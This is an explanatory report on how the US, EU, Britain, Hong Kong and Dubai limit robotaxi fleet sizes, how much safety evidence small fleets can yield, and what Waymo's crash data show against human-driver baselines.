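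Hale reports that volunteers fill some of the gaps by logging the Cybercabs they spot. Registered cars missing from their log could be parked or carrying passengers unnoticed.

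## Where else does the law cap the number of driverless cars?

Texas and Arizona let companies decide how many driverless cars to run, but one federal limit applies in every state. A car without a steering wheel or pedals normally needs an exemption from federal safety standards, and an exemption covers at most 2,500 cars per maker per year. The European Union and Hong Kong also set numerical limits on driverless cars. Britain relies on local consent, and Dubai publishes a growth target.

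### The federal cap

Federal safety standards are written for cars with human drivers. The brake standard requires a hand or foot control, and the wiper and defroster rules exist so that the driver can see out. A carmaker that leaves out such equipment can ask NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, for a temporary exemption.

The U.S. Code allows exemptions from federal vehicle safety standards on several grounds. A robotaxi maker will usually argue that its car is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, and must support this with a detailed analysis. Before granting the exemption, NHTSA must invite public comments and find that it is in the public interest. An exemption on this ground covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12 months and lasts at most two years, though the maker can apply again. Only Congress can raise the 2,500 limit, because it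 is set by statute.

The statute doesn't explain the figure, but the conditions around it suggest that the low number is meant to limit the harm if the agency has misjudged a car, and to stop makers from using exemptions to avoid the standards permanently. Exemptions are temporary, and each car must carry a permanent label listing the standards it is exempt from. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA describes the process as a way to sell a limited number of non-compliant vehicles, "primarily to test new technologies". Congress first passed the section in 1968 and rewrote it in 1972, so it almost certainly didn't have robotaxi fleets in mind.

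The cap limits how many cars a maker can add each year, so a fleet can keep growing if NHTSA renews the exemption. It does not affect Waymo's current fleet, because those cars still have manual controls. Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, more than five times as fast as an exemption would allow. A company that expects to grow this fast has a good reason to pay for steering wheels, even if they go unused, to avoid the cap.

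### Zoox applied and Tesla did not

Zoox's robotaxi has no manual controls. NHTSA first gave the company a narrower exemption for demonstrations, which covered only listed vehicles and barred paid rides (NHTSA). Zoox applied for a commercial exemption in September 2025. The agency received more than a hundred comments, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Many industry groups and disability organisations supported the application, while labour unions criticised it.

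NHTSA (2026) announced that the exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards. It allows up to 2,500 cars in each of the two years, or 5,000 in all. Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*.

The evidence for the exemption mostly concerns the vehicle, while the main uncertainty about a robotaxi is how its software drives. Carrier Management (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said Zoox's systems did better than the waived standards require, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the car would drive properly. NHTSA therefore attached conditions to the exemption, though the law itself contains only a cap. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and it may operate only within "Operational Authorizations"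 that the agency can widen as the software matures.

Tesla certified that its Cybercab meets every applicable standard, so it did not ask for an exemption. The dispute is over whether a maker can self-certify a car that lacks controls the standards mention, as Stan (2026) explains in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. In its audit, NHTSA is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab (NHTSA). Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its answers contains no information, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

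Zoox also certified its own car, in 2022. NHTSA opened an audit in 2023 and didn't end it until 2025, when it granted the demonstration exemption. If Tesla's audit takes as long, the company could have many thousands of Cybercabs on the road before it ends.

If the cap applied to Tesla, it would soon matter. If Cybercabs continued to be added to the Texas register at the late November pace, it would list more than 2,500 of them in January 2027, less than five months after the first ones went into service. If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla would have to change the car, apply for an exemption or wait for new standards.

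### Congress could raise the cap, and NHTSA could bypass it

Two House bills would loosen the federal limit. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would raise the cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles and let exemptions last up to five years, according to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk. If the agency did not decide on a complete application within a year, the exemption would take effect automatically.

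It is unclear whether the 90,000 figure is still in the bill. A committee approved an amended version in May 2026 by 48 votes to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's (2026) draft for that meeting lists no section on exemptions among the vehicle-safety provisions in its table of contents. ITS America's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026), a selective summary of the approved version, does not mention the increase either. Covington still lists a one-year deadline for exemption decisions, though.

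The SELF DRIVE Act would make the cap irrelevant to most robotaxis. Under Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), federal standards could not require manual controls in a car built only to drive itself, provided that passengers can order it to stop safely and then get out. The maker would have to prepare a safety case, give it to NHTSA on request, and report crashes as well as quarterly mileage so officials could calculate national crash rates. The bill has much less support than the other one and passed its subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Bill Sponsor.

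Neither bill had become law by late 2026. The House planned to attach the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act to a large highway bill, which has its own rules for driverless trucks. In July the House put off its vote on that bill until after the August recess, although the existing highway law was due to expire on 30 September (Ogozalek 2026, *Graves*). In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the bill (Wilson 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, has said he hopes for a section on driverless vehicles (Miami Herald).

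NHTSA cannot raise the cap, but it can rewrite the standards so that fewer cars need an exemption. In the first half of 2026 it proposed dropping several requirements for cars without manual controls, including the requirement for a brake pedal. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance as others. In July Morrison said the agency would "absolutely" consider dropping the steering wheel requirement, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

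NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes revising its standards. Its proposals and plans cover seven of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption, all except the one on window glass. These revisions look more likely than a new law to end the cap's effect on robotaxis, because they don't need a vote in Congress.

The agency would also lose some of its control. Zoox accepted the reporting duties and the step-by-step authorizations because it needed an exemption. A company whose car meets the standards needs no approval from NHTSA before it starts. The agency withdrew a proposed voluntary oversight programme, AV STEP, in June 2026, partly because companies' comments suggested that few would join. It is paying for a three-year project to help develop the first standards for how well these systems drive. If it removes the old requirements before that work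 is done, cars without manual controls may be subject to neither a cap nor a driving standard for a few years.

### The European Union and Spain

A 2022 EU regulation let makers get EU-wide approval for fully automated vehicles only as a "small series", which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 of one type per year. The maker has to convince a national approval authority with documents, audits and tests. The European Commission can extend the regulation to larger series if a committee of the member states agrees, so the EU limit is easier to change than one that needs an act of Congress. In June 2026 a United Nations body approved a global technical regulation for automated driving, with support from the EU, the United States and China. That may give the Commission a basis for approving larger numbers.

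Each member state decides where and how driverless cars may operate, so approval of a car does not give its maker the right to run a taxi service. Spain starts with tests under ES-AV, a national scheme run by its traffic directorate. *WeRide, Uber, AVOMO secure Spain's first L4 autonomous passenger vehicle permit* (Sia, 2026) reports that the first phase of WeRide's Madrid project will use dozens of cars, each with a safety operator aboard. The companies describe this number as part of their plan, so it may not be a legal cap. They intend to widen the area as they meet their own operational targets, and to remove the operators later. They must meet further regulatory requirements before they can open a commercial service.

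Germany is at a similar point, with fleets far smaller than 1,500 cars. The Chinese company Momenta has a national permit to test Level 4 cars on city streets, and it began free public rides in Munich with Uber in November 2026, with a safety operator in every car. Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026) describes the German projects as mostly tests or small pilots, and reports that Waymo does not plan to open to the public in Munich until late 2027.

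### Britain, Hong Kong and Dubai

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no maximum fleet size. Ministers grant permits for driverless passenger services, and each permit specifies where the service may run and which vehicles it may use, and can add conditions. Ministers must first consult the emergency services and road authorities. If the service resembles a taxi service, they also need the consent of the local taxi licensing authority.

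British authorities therefore have the veto that San Diego's council has asked California for, and they too could use it to protect taxi drivers. That risk may be greater in Britain, because the office that licenses taxis hears most from the drivers who would lose business.

Hong Kong sets the number of cars in the licence. Its Transport Department issued the first licence in November 2024 to a Baidu company, for ten cars in North Lantau, the area around the airport. The licence names the vehicles and the area, and the department expands the trials in steps, depending on how earlier ones go. Beijing's ten-car permits were similar. Officials can raise the number without new legislation, but the company cannot add cars without their approval.

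Unlike places that cap the number of driverless cars, Dubai has a target for their use. Since 2016, its government has aimed for a quarter of all trips to be driverless by 2030. The target has no direct legal effect on companies, which still need a permit from the Roads and Transport Authority. But the authority is also responsible for meeting the target, which gives it a reason to approve more cars that a regulator concerned only with safety would not have. Because the target counts trips, more trips by existing cars help the authority meet it just as additional cars do.

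| Scheme | Number | Legal form | Who can raise it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | 2,500 cars per maker in 12 months | federal statute | Congress | none set for raising it; makers show equal overall safety to qualify |
| EU small series | 1,500 cars per type per year | 2022 regulation | European Commission with member states | documents, audits and tests for each type |
| Spain's ES-AV | dozens of cars planned in Madrid | national test permit | traffic directorate | results of the test phase |
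| Britain | none in the Act | permit for each service | ministers, with local consent | consultation before each permit |
| Hong Kong | 10 cars in the first licence | licence naming the vehicles | Transport Department | record of earlier trials |
| Dubai | a quarter of trips by 2030 | government target | government | none required for the target |

### Which caps have companies reached?

The caps that clearly restricted companies were small and set for one company at a time. Baidu and Pony.ai each ran all ten of the driverless cars Beijing allowed them, and Cruise had to take half its fleet off the road when California's motor-vehicle department asked. Hong Kong's first licence also set a small cap for a single company.

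Judging by published figures, the larger legal caps have not yet stopped any fleet from growing. Zoox does not publish its fleet size, but it had only just begun charging for rides in August 2026 and has until the end of July 2027 to use its first allotment of 2,500 vehicles. Tesla is growing fast enough to reach the federal cap, but has so far avoided it by self-certifying the Cybercab.

The need for an exemption has probably slowed Zoox more than the cap has. The company waited ten months for a decision and could not charge for rides in its own car during that time. A higher cap would not have shortened that wait, but the one-year deadline in the House bill would limit how long such a decision could take.

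## How much can a capped fleet show about safety?

In April 2023, Beijing allowed each company ten driverless cars. A fleet that small can hurt very few people in a year, but it also drives so few miles that a year without a death is almost no evidence of how often thousands of the same cars would kill people. The rarer the harm, the larger a fleet has to be before its safety record is useful evidence.

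### What a clean record proves

Suppose every mile a driverless car drives carries the same small chance, p, of a death. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − p, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is almost exactly e⁻ᵖⁿ.

Statisticians commonly rule out any death rate p that would have made a clean record over n miles less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate satisfies e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n. After a million miles without a death, the bound is about three deaths per million miles, roughly 275 times the rate for human drivers.

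Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, 3.9 million without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

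Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to almost 580 million.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its reported pace of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. But Kalra and Paddock's condition also requires that nobody died in a crash involving one of the cars.

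The human benchmark is uncertain too. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.19 in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. These averages cover every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects to comparing a new robotaxi on good roads in mild weather with an average that includes drunk drivers and twenty-year-old cars. If human drivers have a lower death rate than average where robotaxis operate, robotaxis need more miles to show that they match it.

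Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers usually takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that it is safer. With a 5% difference, it would need 215 billion miles.

### Ten cars and four thousand

The table is based on each robotaxi driving 50,000 miles a year. This is close to Waymo's average, since its 4,000 cars drive 4 million miles a week, or about 52,000 miles a year each. The table shows how long fleets of different sizes would take to reach the two distances, and how many deaths to expect each year if the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers.

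| Fleet | Miles a year | Time to 275 million miles (deaths) | Time to 1.6 million miles (reported crashes) | Deaths a year if twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cars | 500,000 | 550 years | about 3 years | 0.01 |
| 500 cars | 25 million | 11 years | about 3 weeks | 0.5 |
| 4,000 cars | 200 million | 1.4 years | about 3 days | 4.4 |

A cap of ten cars limits harm very well. Even if the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, the fleet would average about one death every 90 years. But officials who watched the fleet for a year would almost certainly see no deaths, so they could not tell a dangerous system from a safe one.

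Small fleets are better at revealing common problems. If ten cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers, they would have about ten reportable crashes in their first year instead of one, which is enough to stop an expansion. Minimum mileage requirements can also catch only very bad systems. If a company drove the 50,000 miles that California requires at each stage without a crash, a crash-free record would rule out only crash rates more than about 30 times the human rate.

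Officials could use crash rates to estimate the risk of deaths. American drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, so data on crashes builds up much faster than data on deaths. But the estimate works only if robotaxis have a similar mix of minor and serious crashes to human drivers, which they may not. A cautious system might avoid most scrapes at junctions but fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

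A cap also doesn't change the expected harm from gathering the evidence. Over 275 million miles, cars twice as dangerous as human drivers would kill about six people, whether ten cars drive those miles in 550 years or 4,000 cars drive them in 17 months. A small fleet helps by giving officials time to react. If investigators need three months to find the fault after a death and the cars keep running, ten cars will drive another 125,000 miles and almost certainly kill nobody else, while 4,000 cars will drive 50 million miles and kill about one more person on average.

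Even a large fleet can leave officials unsure about safety for a while. If 4,000 cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, they would have about two deaths a year on average, but five or more in roughly one year out of fourteen. A regulator who saw five deaths in the first year would have good reason to worry but no proof that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

### A rule for growing the fleet

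If a fleet has had no mishaps so far, an authority could estimate how much further the cars can drive before the risk of a first one becomes too high. This is easier than proving a death rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this approach into a rule for expanding a fleet in stages.

The rule starts before the cars carry anyone, when an assessor reviews simulations, track tests and the way the company built the system, then states how likely the system is to have no faults that could cause a mishap. The assessor doesn't have to estimate how bad any faults would be, because the method assumes the worst case, which is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon.

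For example, an assessor might be 92% sure that there are no such faults and want to be 95% sure that the next stretch of driving will be free of mishaps. The rule then lets the fleet drive five times as far as it has already driven. The worst case is a fault that had about a 70% chance of staying hidden so far. Over five times that distance, its chance of staying hidden is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so its chance of appearing is about 83%. The assessor put the chance of any fault at 8%, so the chance that a fault exists, has stayed hidden so far and then appears is 8% × 70% × 83%, which is just under the 5% the assessor will accept.

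An assessor who starts out less sure has to allow less driving. One who starts out 82% sure, with the same 95% requirement, can let the fleet drive only as far again as it already has. To be 99% sure of the next stretch while still allowing five times the past distance, the assessor would have to start out 98% sure.

Bishop and colleagues show how a test fleet could grow under such a rule. Their assessor is 80% sure at the start and accepts a 10% risk of a mishap, which allows the fleet to drive three times as much as it already has. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After three months, the fleet has driven 13 car-months without a mishap and may drive another 39, enough to keep nine cars running for a little over four months.

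A growing fleet uses up the allowance sooner because more cars share it. Under the 92% example, a clean year justifies five more years if the fleet stays the same size, but only about 17 more months if the company adds cars at a steady rate. A sudden jump in production shortens the period further. In another example, a company runs five cars for two years and then adds ten a month, and the justified period falls to 10 months at the start of production. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

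This is the best formal argument for gradual growth, and it gives officials a way to choose the size of each step. Shenzhen's draft rules let a company ask for more cars after 1,000 kilometres with a clean record. Under the five-times rule, that record would justify 5,000 more kilometres, which ten cars could cover in less than a week. An authority using the rule would therefore start with a few cars, raise the cap often, and tie each increase to the total distance driven.

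However, a single mishap removes all the confidence built up under this rule, because the calculation depends on the chance that the system has no faults at all. That is reasonable in the first weeks, when a death would be a strong warning. But a fleet as safe as human drivers has about a 10% chance of a death in its first 10 million miles, and a 50% chance by 64 million. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for simple vehicles in controlled places, such as mines, and for the early period of more complex vehicles on public roads. It would stop being suitable for a city robotaxi fleet as the fleet's mileage grew.

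Strong evidence gathered before launch can also reduce the distance a fleet must drive to demonstrate its death rate. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation in which an assessor starts out 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target of one death per 100 million miles. The assessor then needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars meet the target. The result depends heavily on that initial confidence, which few assessors could justify.

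### The cost of waiting

Delaying driverless cars can lead to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND report, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared a policy that lets people buy driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the short term “in nearly all conditions”, according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in any of the cases they tried.

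RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

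These numbers depend on assumptions about how the cars would spread and improve. In the model, documented in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), users supply the rate of adoption, the safety of the cars at the start and later, and the cars' effect on how much people travel. The model then calculates deaths from these inputs.

The most important assumption is that the cars need wide use on public roads to become much safer. If a company could improve them as much with simulations and a small fleet, waiting would lead to far fewer extra deaths. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that deaths could be about equal under the two policies if safety improved quickly without wide deployment, but they consider this implausible. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband had worked on Google's driverless cars and co-founded the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, and states that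 neither he nor the companies influenced the work.

At today's fleet sizes, few additional people would die as a direct result of a cap. If human drivers drove the 200 million miles that 4,000 robotaxis drive in a year, about 2.2 people would die in crashes. Replacing those drivers with robotaxis that are 10% safer would save about one life every five years, while robotaxis that are 90% safer would save about two lives a year.

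The greater harm would come later, if early caps delayed mass adoption. If driverless cars drove 80% of all American miles and were 90% safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 27,000 deaths a year, based on the 37,000 road deaths in 2016. Reaching that point even a year later would mean many more deaths. But a cap would cause that delay only if it was what held the technology back, and the larger legal caps have not yet stopped any fleet from growing.

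Officials would also struggle to apply the early-release policy, because they couldn't tell when a car had become 10% safer. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet that was 10% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 51 billion miles to have a good chance of showing that it caused fewer deaths. That would take 4,000 cars more than 250 years. A fleet of the same size that was 75% safer would need roughly 600 million miles, or about three years. The stricter standard delays the benefits, but it is the only one of the two that officials could check against deaths.

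Kalra told RAND that there was still no way to know whether cars had reached a given level of safety before people used them widely. She also warned that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thinks the right time to release the cars is probably when they are somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

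Koopman, an American specialist in driverless-car safety, agrees that cars needn't be perfect, but argues that a lower total of deaths is only one of several requirements. He imagines a world in which driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit by a speeding car in a school crossing. Most people would reject that result. He also wants companies to show that their cars obey traffic laws and don't shift risk onto groups such as pedestrians.

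His argument supports releasing cars in stages even when they are safer on average. A small fleet can reveal some of these patterns, such as driving past stopped school buses, long before it can show anything about deaths. The early-release argument is much stronger against a ban that lasts until cars are almost perfect than against a cap that rises as evidence comes in.

### Why updates weaken old miles

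All these calculations assume that the cars will keep behaving as they did when they built their record. But robotaxi companies keep changing the software, and a new version can have faults that the old one lacked. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) point out in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that, under standard statistical methods, any change to a system or its use cancels the earlier evidence. Repeating all the driving after each update would be far too expensive.

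If a company updates its software every month, ten cars drive only about 42,000 miles on each version, too few to establish even the rate of ordinary crashes. A fleet of 4,000 drives almost 17 million. That is more than enough to establish crash and injury rates, but only about 6% of the miles needed to put a bound on the death rate.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues work out when miles driven by an old version of the car can still count as evidence that a new version is safe. The company has to show that the new version is very probably at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. For example, the company might add an independent monitor that can stop the car in an emergency. Unless the engineers have made a mistake, the new version can fail only where the old one would have failed too.

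Miles driven on the old version can raise confidence in the new one only so far. If one such change in twenty has made a system less safe, even a billion clean miles on the old version can't guarantee more than 95% confidence that the new one is at least as safe before it has driven anywhere. Retraining the software that recognises pedestrians is harder to justify this way than adding a monitor, because retraining can improve performance in most situations and worsen it in a few.

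A change in where or when the cars drive has a similar effect. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict safety in winter, and a few test cars can't sample every area where a large fleet will work. California could not tell from Waymo's long record on city streets how its cars would handle construction zones on freeways. An authority that approves a new area or road type should therefore give the old miles less weight.

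The records also need enough detail to show which failures were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can brake when there is no danger or fail to brake when there is. In their example, it makes two mistakes of each kind in 50,000 decisions. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show how often the monitor missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to be cautious.

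### Faults that stop many cars at once

Mile counts are a poor guide to common-mode failures, such as the one suspected in Wuhan. The 3/n rule treats each mile as a separate test, so 4,000 cars provide evidence 400 times as fast as ten. But if all the cars depend on the same data centre, each of its failures is a single test of how they cope, so a year of operation provides no more of these tests with 4,000 cars than with ten.

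For faults that can stop the whole fleet, the better measure of exposure is how long the system has been running. After one year without a fleet-wide stoppage, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about three stoppages a year. After three years without one, it is still about one a year. Adding cars makes each stoppage worse but doesn't help officials learn about these faults any faster.

Crash statistics can also miss harm. Police reported no injuries from the Wuhan outage, so it would add nothing to an injury rate. Deaths and injuries per mile also don't capture the effect on ambulances and other traffic, unless officials trace later harm to the blocked road.

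A cap on the number of cars in one area limits how bad a single failure can be, so it is more useful here than for learning about deaths. Officials could require a company to test how its cars respond to a lost connection by deliberately disconnecting some of them, first on a closed course and then on quiet streets. A company could also install each update on a small part of its fleet first, so that a faulty version can't stop every car at once.

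## Did staged rollout make robotaxis safer?

Waymo's driverless cars injure people much less often than human drivers do in the same cities. It is harder to show that permits are the reason, because Waymo's safety record in Arizona and Texas, which require little before a launch, is at least as good as its record in California. There is too little public evidence to tell whether other companies' robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

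### Waymo's figures

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not how far the cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless miles anyway, so researchers can work out its crash rate. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo have compared it with police records in several journal papers. The first covered 7.1 million miles. It found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers have, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of federal crash reports. A 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

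Waymo now applies the same method to 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. The human figures in the table are the number of crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
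|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

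The human baseline comes from police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the baseline for injuries, since NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

Waymo gives no separate result for deaths. It has not driven enough miles in these cities for a difference from human drivers to be statistically clear.

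Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to get hurt. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, against 66% of crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%. By this measure, empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. They don't explain why crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

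Empty trips also add traffic, which could offset some of the benefit. At Waymo's current crash rate, though, injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

### Checks from insurers

Waymo chose the method behind these figures, so it matters that others have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research group that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 977 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024.

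The main difficulty was that companies had to report scrapes that ordinary drivers would never mention. In one report, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The researchers dropped incidents that happened off public roads, had a human driving or weren't really crashes. They then read the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars.

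Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of roads. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars, and that 40% reduction could be due to chance. Jang found a similar pattern across all the companies that file federal reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind.

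The IIHS comparison is imprecise in places. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo probably did more of its driving on slow streets. Some categories also contain very few crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes.

The choice of baseline affects the size of Waymo's safety advantage most in San Francisco, but Waymo comes out ahead with either one. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. IIHS also averages over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo concentrates on the places where its cars drive. By IIHS's counts, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% below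 the human rate. Even Waymo's own, higher count of its injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, is 47% below IIHS's baseline.

Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on a different measure, how often other people claim for damage or injury. Its first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims. A second covered about 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to Waymo. Compared only with cars from 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. This partly answers Koopman's objection to baselines that include very old cars. Claims also don't depend on which crashes a company decides to report, though some claims for recent crashes may arrive years later.

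### What other companies disclose

IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Zoox because the company did not publish how many miles its cars had driven. NHTSA's files for 2021 to 2024 contain 53 relevant Zoox crashes, ten of them serious enough that someone might have called the police. Only Waymo and Cruise filed reports marked as driverless, so the ten Zoox crashes are little evidence of how Zoox's cars drive without staff aboard.

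Tesla launched its service in June 2025, after the period IIHS studied. Six days before the launch, NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of the most minor incidents. A raw count of Tesla's crashes would therefore look better than Waymo's older counts even if the two companies' cars drove equally well. Tesla announces mileage totals, but these are useful only alongside crash counts sorted by severity, like those in Waymo's data.

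Chinese companies publish even less safety data, and none of the totals they advertise is a crash rate. Officials may know more from the operating data companies send them, but outsiders cannot check whether Beijing's careful, staged rollout made robotaxis safer than Wuhan's faster one did.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the American data isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Three people read every crash account by hand, and the fleets are growing. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make every company report its miles by month and place, with driverless miles listed separately. Without that, an authority can properly tie permits to safety only for companies that volunteer their mileage.

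### The same company under different rules

The figures do not show Waymo doing better against human drivers in California, where permits are strict, than in Arizona or Texas. We would expect a better result in California if strict permits made cars drive more safely.

| City | State rules | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | strict | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
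| Los Angeles | strict | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Phoenix | light | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Austin | light | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |

San Francisco has the largest reduction and Los Angeles the smallest, both in California. Waymo's mileage-weighted injury rate is about 0.76 in the two Californian cities and 0.55 in Phoenix and Austin. Streets that are harder to drive could easily explain that difference.

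This comparison can detect only a local effect. Waymo uses much the same driving system everywhere, so anything it improved to satisfy California also made its cars safer in Phoenix. A better test would examine a large company that had never operated in a strict state. Tesla's driverless service in Texas comes close, but it doesn't yet have a comparable public record.

Waymo also rolls out in stages where the law doesn't require it. According to Waymo, its Dallas service opened in February 2026 to people on an interest list, served nearly 150,000 of them, and opened to everyone on 4 August. Waymo tests its cars without a driver on the city's freeways before it takes passengers there. In Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, it planned to carry its own employees before the public. Of those four cities, only San Diego is in California. Staged rollout may well have made Waymo's cars safer,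 but the company designed many of the stages itself.

Between 2023 and 2024, Waymo's driverless miles more than quadrupled, while its rate of police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. The rate fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco. This is consistent with Waymo learning from experience, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the change could be due to chance.

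### Different companies under the same rules

Waymo and Cruise held the same kinds of California permits and drove in San Francisco at the same time. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared their early crash rates with those of human ride-hail drivers there. Waymo crashed less often than the human drivers over about a million driverless miles. Cruise drove about 750,000 driverless miles under two kinds of permit and crashed far more often than the human drivers under both.

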